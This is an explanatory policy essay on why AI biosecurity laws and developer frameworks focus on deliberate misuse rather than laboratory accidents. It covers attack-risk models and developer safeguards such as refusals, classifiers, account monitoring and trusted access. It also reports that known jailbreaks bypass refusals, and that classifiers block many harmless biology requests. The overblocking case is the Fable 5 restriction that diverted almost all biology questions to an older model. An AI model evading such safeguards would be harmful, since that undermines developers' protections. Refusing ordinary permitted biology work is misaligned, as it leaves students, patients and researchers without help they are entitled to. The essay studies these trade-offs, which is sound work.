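# Why AI biosecurity policy and developer safeguards concentrate on malicious misuse

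## What biosafety and biosecurity mean, and how far AI policy leans towards misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to, or accidental release of, dangerous biological material. Biosecurity means preventing its theft, unauthorised acquisition or deliberate release. Laboratories that handle live pathogens need both. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have also been writing rules on how AI systems might contribute to biological harm. Those rules lean heavily towards biosecurity, dealing at length with people who want to cause harm and only briefly with well-meaning scientists who might cause it by mistake.

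*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, makes nearly the same distinction, using "biosecurity" for deliberate or unauthorised acts and "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research. Some writers on AI use "biosecurity" more loosely, for protection against biological catastrophe of any origin, so a reader can easily miss that a passage under that heading does not cover accidents.

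Suppose a university laboratory keeps a strain of influenza that spreads easily through the air. A researcher tears a glove, fails to notice, and goes home infected. This is a laboratory accident, meaning an unintended infection, exposure or escape arising from laboratory work, whatever the purpose of the work. If a colleague with a grudge instead steals a vial and opens it in a railway station, that is an attack. Both could cause the same epidemic, but they call for different safeguards. Better gloves, a better cabinet and a habit of reporting spills might have stopped the accident, while a background check, a locked freezer and an inventory might have stopped the attack. A background check would not have stopped the accident, because the researcher meant no harm.

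An AI model could have helped either of them. It might have suggested the experiment that made the strain so transmissible, which would be dual-use research because its results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Misuse means the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm, so only the colleague's use of the model would count.

AI policy also uses the term uplift, which means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. In one randomised study that Chan and colleagues review, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to building a virus, and access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to finish them. A 2026 study of tasks done on a computer found that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Neither result depends on the person's intentions. A model that makes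 a would-be attacker more capable does the same for an honest student, who may then attempt work beyond their training.

The catastrophic tail is the set of rare, extremely severe outcomes, such as a pandemic that kills many millions. Most AI rules on biology apply only to outcomes somewhere towards this tail, but their starting points differ widely. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in Californian law, thousands of deaths or grave injuries at OpenAI, and, for one of Anthropic's thresholds, consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A severity cut-off excludes nearly all known laboratory accidents, which typically infect one person or a handful, but it also excludes the known attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and fall short of all these casualty counts. Severity alone therefore cannot explain why some rules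 mention attackers and leave out accidents, so their wording has to be examined too.

### The wording of American law and policy

The plainest example is California's *SB 53* (2025), a law governing developers of the largest AI models. Most of its duties depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from one of three things. The one that covers biology is a model giving expert-level help with the "creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". The other two are a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

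If a vaccine laboratory followed a model's mistaken advice on how to inactivate a virus, and the virus escaped and killed 60 people, the deaths would, on a plain reading, fall outside the definition. The laboratory's stock would not be a weapon, and the model's conduct would not be any of the listed crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) or an evasion of control. The same definition determines which risks developers must assess in their published frameworks and most of what they must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the gap extends to those duties.

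California's legislators wrote in their findings of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. They expected malfunctions in the AI system itself, but the biological risk they named was deliberate attack.

California's SB 53 does not seem to have lost an accident clause in negotiation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), listed the concessions that the bill's backers had made to its opponents. They gave up independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention an accident clause, although it refers in general terms to narrowed definitions, which may have affected accidents. The backers also agreed to limit certain categories of reportable incident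 to those that actually result in harm. This leaves out near misses in those categories, including narrowly avoided accidents as well as failed attacks, and safety professionals learn a great deal from near misses.

Federal policy also leans towards preventing misuse. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (reprinted with staff comments by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; CNAS, 2025). Under "Invest in Biosecurity", the administration warns of "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" and proposes a layered system "designed to screen for malicious actors". Two of the three proposed actions concern companies that make DNA to order. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer, and suppliers would share data to catch "potentially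 fraudulent or malicious customers". The third is to continue national-security tests of AI models. This kind of screening is meant to let legitimate customers through, and they include honest laboratories with careless safety cultures.

The emphasis predates that administration. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI gave several agencies 210 days to plan classified tests of whether models could "generate or exacerbate deliberate" biological threats, according to a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summary (2024). The word "deliberate" leaves accidents outside the scope of these tests.

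Outside commentators have mostly pushed in the same direction. In the CNAS edition of the Action Plan, the comment on the biosecurity passage recommends closer monitoring of China's work on AI and biotechnology, including possible bioweapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) names bioterrorism in the title of its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

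### The thresholds that AI companies set

The largest developers publish frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must add protections or hold it back. Three of these frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each has two levels that cover biology. CBRN, which recurs in them, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

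| Framework and level | What the model could do | Words that fix the concern | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapon | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, higher | Stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
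| OpenAI, High | Help novices create known biological or chemical threats | "terror events by non-state actors" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat with no human involved | "novel threat vector"; "without human intervention" | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Give uplift to actors with low to medium resources | "material risk of CBRN attacks" | Significant but not severe |
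| Google DeepMind, critical level | Give uplift to the same actors | Chapter heading: "Misuse" | Severe |

The names of Anthropic's thresholds imply intent, since a weapon is made to cause harm. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to better track "the threat model of concern", but the threshold still focused on weapons.

One sentence in the policy is broader than its heading. For the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" through its products. Read alone, this would cover careless users as well as malicious ones, but the measures that follow cover only malicious ones: restrictions that resist jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards), quick action against people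 who break the usage policy, and precautions against theft of the model itself. Elsewhere, the policy covers a kind of accident in its threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage if directed towards that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently". That accident would be in how people direct an AI system, not in how they handle a pathogen.

OpenAI's document is the most explicit about whom its safeguards are meant to stop. Its appendix of safeguards has one part on malicious users, one on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and one on security controls. It has no part on well-meaning users who make mistakes. The document's rules for choosing which dangers to track may help to exclude such users. A tracked danger has to be "net new", meaning that the outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with the tools of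 2021. It would be new for terrorists with little training to be able to make a pathogen. Laboratories already have accidents without AI, so anyone proposing to track accidents would need to show a change in their scale or frequency. This makes the test harder for accidents to meet, though OpenAI has not said that it left them out for this reason.

OpenAI routinely applies the lower of its two levels, High. When it launched an AI agent that could act on a user's behalf, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* paraphrased the threshold as meaningfully helping "a novice to create severe biological harm". That wording could include a novice with no malicious intent, though the underlying framework refers to terror. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High in biology, including the cheapest.

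OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. This is a reasonable point about attackers, who must get into a laboratory or build one, but it offers no reassurance about accidents, because they happen to people who already have access.

Google DeepMind's framework excludes accidental harm more through its structure than through its thresholds. The critical level refers neutrally to "actors" and "additional expected harm", which could cover a clumsy actor. But the level belongs to a chapter on misuse, which the company defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. The company's testers seem to read it that way. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for scenarios in which the model could give threat actors meaningful uplift, and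 acknowledges that the resulting harm estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on common sources. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI acknowledges the influence of Anthropic's policy and of a Meta framework. A phrase that one company chose in 2023 can appear in a statute two years later without anybody having weighed accidents against attacks again. The shared wording shows that the emphasis on misuse exists, but not that half a dozen bodies independently judged it to be right.

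### Where accidents do appear

The strongest exception to this focus on misuse is the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must analyse, and the first is the risk of enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents".

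The words "or accidents" after "attacks" were evidently deliberate, since Appendix 1.1 also gives "major accidents" among its examples of risks to consider. The list of possible sources of risk includes models that hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), unreliable performance, control of physical systems, and the use of a model for tasks beyond its abilities. These are also among the most obvious ways an AI system could cause a laboratory accident.

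The detail is thinner. The sentence that explains the CBRN entry turns at once to "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing the impact achieved, with "related weapons or materials". It opens with "This includes", so it does not cancel the word "accidents", and "materials" is broader than California's "weapon". Still, it describes the attack and leaves the accident undescribed. The duties that follow are a mixture:

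- **Scenarios.** Signatories must write "appropriate" risk scenarios for each danger. A company could write one about a laboratory leak. Nothing in that measure obliges it to.
- **Testing.** Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as "misuse actors" could. They must also test it in the setting where the company expects people to use it, which for a laboratory assistant would mean ordinary scientific work.
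- **Safeguards.** These must hold up under "adversarial pressure". The examples include filters, refusals and access limited to vetted users, and a vetted user can still make a mistake.
- **Incident reports.** Intent makes no difference here. If a model's involvement led to a death, the company must report within 10 days of learning of that involvement, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. Companies must also take account of near misses when they review their risks.

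So the Code does cover accidents, but more fully after they happen than before. If someone died because of a faulty AI-written protocol, the Code would call for a report to the EU's AI Office with an analysis of the root cause. Before an accident, the company has wide discretion over whether to look for such risks at all. That discretion may matter less than it seems if companies meet their legal duties in other documents. Anthropic notes that it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so the fact that its main policy omits accidents does not prove that the company never considers them.

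OpenAI's Critical level is a different kind of exception because its test doesn't consider human intent. A model reaches this level if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a dangerous agent "without human intervention". An automated laboratory pursuing a legitimate project could meet that test, and OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, the accompanying description of the risk is about "proliferating" the ability to create such agents, which again suggests a concern about the capability reaching people who would misuse it.

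Among non-governmental groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) comes closest to giving accidents equal standing. Its *Public Comment Response to RFI*, a submission to the US government, warned that AI agents working in laboratories with advanced robotics may pursue scientific advances "in ways that are unpredictable and unsafe", or that someone could instruct them to do harm. NTI classed both as "biosecurity risks", the looser usage mentioned earlier.

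In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins also mentions accidents, as part of an argument for testing less. She writes that it is neither possible nor practical to test models for every capability that could lead to a "biology-related accident or deliberately harmful action". She recommends that government testers start with the outcomes they most want to prevent, above all pandemics, and work back to the capabilities that could produce them. Taken at face value, this method gives attacks no priority over accidents, since a pandemic is equally bad however it starts, but most of her examples involve bad actors.

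### Laboratories have accident rules of their own

Outside AI policy, the law covers laboratory accidents extensively. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a manual that sorts work with pathogens into four biosafety levels, each with its own equipment and procedures. Institutions that take NIH money for work with recombinant DNA must run biosafety committees and report significant accidents. Laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the government regulates as threats to public health or agriculture, must report releases and staff exposures as well as thefts and losses. The 2025 executive order on biological research has both "safety" and "security" in its title.

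The gap in current AI policy can be partly defended as a division of labour, in which biosafety officers handle accidents and AI developers handle the new danger that their products create. Rules on laboratory protective equipment, for example, would be out of place in SB 53. But laboratory rules attach to a building, a pathogen or a source of funds, and they place no duty on the company whose model designed the experiment. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and works with unlisted organisms also escapes much of the American system. Chan and colleagues complain that developers and policymakers have yet to set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the model capabilities that create the greatest biosafety or biosecurity risks, which suggests that nobody planned this division of labour.

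There are several possible reasons why AI policy concentrates on biosecurity and largely leaves out biosafety. Some argue that deliberate attackers account for the worst outcomes, so the emphasis matches the risk. A more practical explanation is that a developer can refuse a user's request but cannot run anyone's laboratory. It may also be that American officials already had a bioterrorism policy from the 1990s and fitted AI into it, that people judge intended harm as worse than accidental harm of the same size, or that the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 made accidents an awkward subject for scientists. The opposing view is that AI is making laboratory accidents a larger concern and that policy should give them more attention.

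Several of these explanations can be true together. A company might focus on attackers because refusing requests is the tool it has, borrow its wording from an older policy, and still be right about where the danger lies. If attackers do account for most of the risk of catastrophe, the focus is justified whatever its origins. If they don't, developers' limited reach would partly excuse the companies, but it would not excuse legislators, who can regulate laboratories as well as models.

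## The argument that deliberate attackers account for the worst outcomes

The most direct defence of the emphasis on misuse is that deliberate releases are likely to cause most of the deaths from biological catastrophes. People who hold this view can accept that laboratory accidents are common and serious biological attacks rare. Some of them also direct funding. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The programme has given out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast.

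Part of the argument is that rare, very large attacks account for most of the expected deaths (the number killed multiplied by the probability), even though nearly all attacks are small. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) drew on earlier studies of death tolls from terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. Those tolls roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a fixed factor, here about three. An attack on the scale of 1,000 deaths is therefore about 30 times rarer than an attack that kills one person, but it kills 1,000 times as many, so it adds about 30 times as much to expected deaths. Extending the pattern to attacks that kill billions goes far beyond the sparse data, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves called the extrapolation "naive".

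A power law in the severity of attacks isn't enough to show that the worst attacks would be more harmful than the worst accidents, because the severity of accidents could have a heavy tail too. The argument also needs a reason why an attacker would cause more extreme harm than a careless laboratory.

### What an attacker can choose

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who invented CRISPR-based gene drive (a way of spreading an engineered trait through a wild population), gave the reason in another interview with 80,000 Hours: "Nature is not trying to kill us." Natural pathogens hit human weak spots only by luck. Accidents are similar, because a leak releases whatever the laboratory was holding, which it may have chosen because the organism was common, easy to grow or medically interesting. An attacker can choose an agent for the harm it does. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that evolution is unlikely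 to produce a pathogen with the highest possible transmissibility, lethality and global reach at once, but biotechnology might let someone combine them.

Esvelt extends this reasoning to COVID-19 in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, where he infers that it was not a deliberate release "because anything deliberate would be more severe". His inference assumes a competent attacker, but most of the few groups known to have tried biological weapons were not competent.

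An attacker can also choose where an outbreak starts, and in how many places. Esvelt contrasts a release at several airports with a natural spillover or a laboratory accident, which would begin at a single location. He uses the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus as a benchmark. It infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Health planners hope to have a new vaccine working and approved in that time, but Esvelt thinks that would be much too slow for an outbreak that started in many cities at once. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), his paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considers the simultaneous release of many different viruses, which he thinks could threaten the stability of civilisation.

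A laboratory accident usually happens once, near people who know what the laboratory was working on. If they notice the accident and are willing to report it, officials can test the people exposed for the right disease and trace the first contacts. An attacker, by contrast, chooses when to release a pathogen and has every reason to hide the release.

Deliberate attackers can also adapt to defenses. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie writes that even if scientists prepared for a large share of possible diseases, a determined adversary "could simply switch to alternative attacks". A vaccine against nine of the ten most likely agents would prevent most of the harm from accidents involving those ten, because which agent leaks does not depend on which ones the vaccine covers. An attacker who knew about the vaccine would turn to the tenth. Attackers who fail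 can learn from the failure and become more dangerous when they try again. They can also change methods altogether, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it pursued chemical and biological weapons and bought a uranium mine. Laboratories have repeated accidents too, but they become safer when they learn from them.

Because attackers can adapt, Snyder-Beattie favours defences that don't require anyone to guess the biological agent, such as respirators and air filters. These would work just as well against a virus that escaped by accident. So someone who believes that attackers account for most of the risk can still spend much of a budget on measures that work regardless of intent.

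### Where the reasoning is weaker

The contrast between an agent chosen by an attacker and whatever a laboratory accident happens to release is too sharp. Some scientists work on organisms precisely because they are dangerous, and others may create something dangerous without realising it. The clearest example, from Snyder-Beattie's own interview, is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several laboratories were looking into making them because the science was exciting, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work with about $4 million. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10%. A state weapons programme can also accidentally release an agent it selected to kill.

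Much of the evidence that people cite for this view compares human-caused risks with natural ones, rather than deliberate attacks with accidents. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critical series of blog posts, objects that he gives too little support for such figures. Even if his figures are right, "engineered" describes how a pathogen was made, not how it was released. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a University of Oxford alumni article about his book, glosses the word as "i.e. deliberate", but the estimate does not specify that. Another paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, attributes the vast majority of catastrophic biological risk to "human agency", a term that also covers careless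 researchers.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in a study that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used as a source, assessed American research on pathogens that might cause pandemics. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk from an accidental outbreak. The study was detailed, though it covered only one kind of research and predates today's AI models. People who think attackers account for most of the risk therefore need to explain what has changed or what the study left out. They usually answer that many more people will become able to carry out an attack.

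### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of that possibility. An attacker has to get through a series of steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. For a group of equally capable actors, the expected number of successful attacks is

*number of actors × chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × … × chance of passing step N.*

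Actors differ greatly in power, meaning their resources and skill. Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and a handful of strong ones. They also assume that the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 10 strong actors, each with a 90% chance. If an attack takes six steps, the weak actors together can expect 0.01 successes and the strong ones about 5.3. The strong actors are the greater threat by a factor of more than 500, because each weak actor has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing all six steps. If the attack takes only two steps, the weak actors can expect 100 successes and the strong ones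 about 8. With these numbers, the strong actors are the greater threat whenever an attack takes four or more steps.

Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in their full curves. If a biological event occurred, the most likely culprit would be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak actors. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the most likely culprits. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits the overall chance of success. If someone has a 90% chance at each of five steps and a 0.1% chance at the sixth, making the first five certain would less than double their overall chance, while raising the sixth to 1% would multiply it by ten.

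### Which terms AI could change

AI could affect nearly every term in the formula, and because the terms multiply, modest changes to several of them can have a large combined effect. If a model doubled an attacker's chance of success at each of three difficult steps, the overall chance would rise eightfold. If it also doubled the number of people who tried, the expected number of successes would rise sixteenfold.

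**The number of actors.** Esvelt's 2022 paper forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. The number of actors also depends on how many people want to try. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models could encourage attempts merely by making biological weapons seem within reach. He points out that al-Qaeda began a serious effort to obtain anthrax only after American officials had talked publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, jefftk similarly predicts that cheaper and easier technology will widen the range of people who would try, which would make the small attacks of the past a poor guide to future ones.

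*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divides a deliberate biological attack into six steps: forming the intent, planning, obtaining biological data, creating the organism, testing it and dispersing it. It tentatively rates the first three as already easy to achieve, and creation and testing as the hardest. Help from AI would therefore matter most in the later steps. The paper judged AI tools too immature to replace any step reliably, but it predates the more capable AI agents of 2026. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* lists three ways future systems might lower the barriers: helping to identify viruses with epidemic potential, coaching people in laboratory skills, and helping to plan and carry out the attack.

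Sources disagree about whether AI would make a successful attack more harmful. Sandbrink argues that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while biological design tools, which are trained on biological data, might let experts create something worse than any known pathogen. *Towards Risk Analysis* argues that there is no reason to think an AI tool would find a design that enough rounds of conventional engineering could not, and recommends assuming similar consequences with or without AI until somebody shows otherwise. If Sandbrink is right, accidents could get worse too. He recognises this, and describes the danger of such pathogens if people release them "accidentally or deliberately".

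The sharpest challenge to this picture comes from Montague (2023), who agrees that accidents are the lesser worry. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* argues that the hardest step by far is establishing that a new organism will spread in the real world. Spread depends mostly on the surroundings, such as people's immune systems and behaviour, so nobody can predict it from the organism's design, and Montague concludes that AI would not help much. On this account, only a deliberate programme with large resources could manage this step, so neither well-meaning scientists nor poorly funded terrorists could engineer a global catastrophe. Montague therefore argues that governments should put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into detecting big secret programmes.

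Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attributed most of the danger to the large number of weak actors. But their abstract reports as its main result that stronger actors pose most of the danger, and that weak actors overtake them only as an attack comes to require fewer steps. Montague's estimate that the decisive step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones rests on theory rather than measurement. His argument for dismissing accidents also applies only to engineered organisms. It does not cover accidents at a laboratory that collects a natural virus which can already spread and to which people have no immunity.

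His objection separates the claim that attackers account for most of the risk from the claim that novices account for much of it. The two are often made together, but the first could be true without the second, and refusals and filters in a public chatbot are aimed largely at novices. Nelson has raised a related concern. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies and those around them concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states and organised groups.

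### An invented example with accidents included

Sandberg and Nelson's chain starts with intent, so it can rank attackers against each other but not against a careless laboratory. Other models exclude accidents by definition. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from AI as intentional before tracing how the harm would occur. A fair comparison has to include both attacks and accidents in the same calculation. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

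Suppose laboratories have 20 serious escapes in a century, and each kills 1,000 people, for a total of 20,000 deaths. If each escape also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million, that adds 200,000 expected deaths. More than nine-tenths of the roughly 220,000 expected deaths from accidents would then come from the small chance of a pandemic.

Suppose that somebody makes one serious attempt in the same century at an attack that could kill 100 million people. With a 5% chance of success, the expected toll is 5 million, more than 20 times the toll from accidents. With a 0.1% chance, it is 100,000, less than half the toll from accidents. The attack has the higher expected toll if its chance of success is above about 0.22%, or roughly 1 in 450. The argument persuades many people because this threshold is so low. But nobody can reliably estimate so small a probability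 for an event that has never happened.

The bar moves if the other inputs change:

| Change to the example | Expected deaths from accidents | Success chance at which attacks match accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220,000 | 0.22% |
| Ten serious attempts a century instead of one | 220,000 | 0.022% |
| A successful attack kills 10 million, not 100 million | 220,000 | 2.2% |
| Each escape has a 1-in-100 chance of starting a pandemic | 2.02 million | About 2% |

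An attacker could raise the toll of a successful attack by choosing a deadlier agent and releasing it in several places. If there were repeated attempts, each would need a lower chance of success for attacks to account for the most expected deaths. Capable AI would be expected to increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success. If attacks do account for the most expected deaths, the aim of preventing as many of those deaths as possible would be enough to explain why officials and companies concentrate on misuse.

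## The argument that AI developers can refuse users but cannot run laboratories

Another explanation for the emphasis on misuse is that AI companies concentrate on the danger they can affect by deciding what their models answer and who may use them. This explanation does not depend on how many people attackers or accidents might kill. The companies do not control gloves, ventilation, staff training or waste disposal in a customer's laboratory. If the influenza researcher who tore a glove had consulted a chatbot first, its developer could have declined to help with the experiment but could not have made the researcher check the glove.

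### How developers withhold answers

A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a request. Developers produce refusals mainly through training, rewarding the model for turning down harmful requests until it usually does. This is inexpensive, but the model cannot check whether a user who claims to be a virologist is one. Refusals are also unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that widely known jailbreaks can bypass them in most AI models that have no further protection.

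Companies therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block those in a restricted category. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules about which content to allow, produce training examples from the rules, train the classifier on those examples, and test whether it still catches dangerous requests. When a classifier detects restricted content in a conversation with Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the request to a less capable model.

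Developers have difficulty deciding which requests to refuse because dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Attackers can also describe their work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably harmless.

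Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly stops honest people. Suppose one in a million biology questions comes from someone planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it would probably stop the attacker's question and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Developers can also look for patterns across a user's requests and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. In February 2026 it reported that it had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact, because the results were not useful enough to act on. Four months later it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business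 customers' traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy, and someone banned by one company can still use another company's model.

Trusted access means giving restricted capabilities only to users whose identity, institution or purpose the developer has checked. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. A few hundred other users had exemptions, and people with US security clearances could use a separate government product without the classifiers. Anthropic had recently begun exempting individual employees of large organisations rather than whole organisations.

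Scientists at smaller or less well-known institutions may find such access harder to get. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. In *BioTIER*, a study of how models handle biology questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out several weaknesses in vetting: users may share their credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise staff, and intent is harder to verify than identity.

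A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for a very small category of knowledge, such as protocols for obtaining the most dangerous live pathogens. But vetted scientists then cannot get that knowledge from the model either. A capable model might also work some of it out from the biology left in the training data, or from documents a user supplies.

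RAND, a research organisation, has proposed something similar for the data itself. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Steph Guerra, the proposal's lead author, is more worried about open biological tools and datasets than about those that drug companies keep private. Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Owens notes that such restrictions could slow research.

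Most of these controls work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can then run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or vetting. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less. Removing material from the training data before release still has an effect afterwards, though users can train the model on that material themselves.

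All these controls act on information, so they could prevent an accident only if a laboratory gave up a risky experiment because it couldn't get an answer. Trusted access largely removes that benefit, because vetted users often work in the laboratories that hold pathogens. OpenAI does consider an applicant's biosafety controls before granting special access, so developers have some influence over laboratories.

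### From known weapons to most advanced biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore blocked a narrow class of information related to those weapons and left most biology available.

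In February 2026 the classifiers still had much the same purpose. Anthropic aimed them at individuals or small groups with limited resources who wanted known weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give weapons programmes significant help with novel weapons, so its only measure against those was to keep monitoring what its models could do. In discussing novel weapons, Anthropic briefly mentioned accidents, writing that such a weapon might be deployed "deliberately or inadvertently".

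This changed with Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons-related questions was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors were seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, its newest models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a gene-therapy virus, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

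Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a restriction that diverted almost all biology questions to an older model. In August it narrowed the restriction, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That month it also said it was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. Its later *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which it describes as its most capable model for life-sciences research, is available only to vetted organisations.

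This shift partly addresses Nelson and Hersman's complaint that AI companies neglect states and organised groups. By August, Anthropic was citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

OpenAI has also divided access into levels. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its main models for legitimate biological work, and a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for those that need its strongest biological capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI began sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers of biosecurity tools (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Institutions in its special access programme get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with turning an organism into a weapon.

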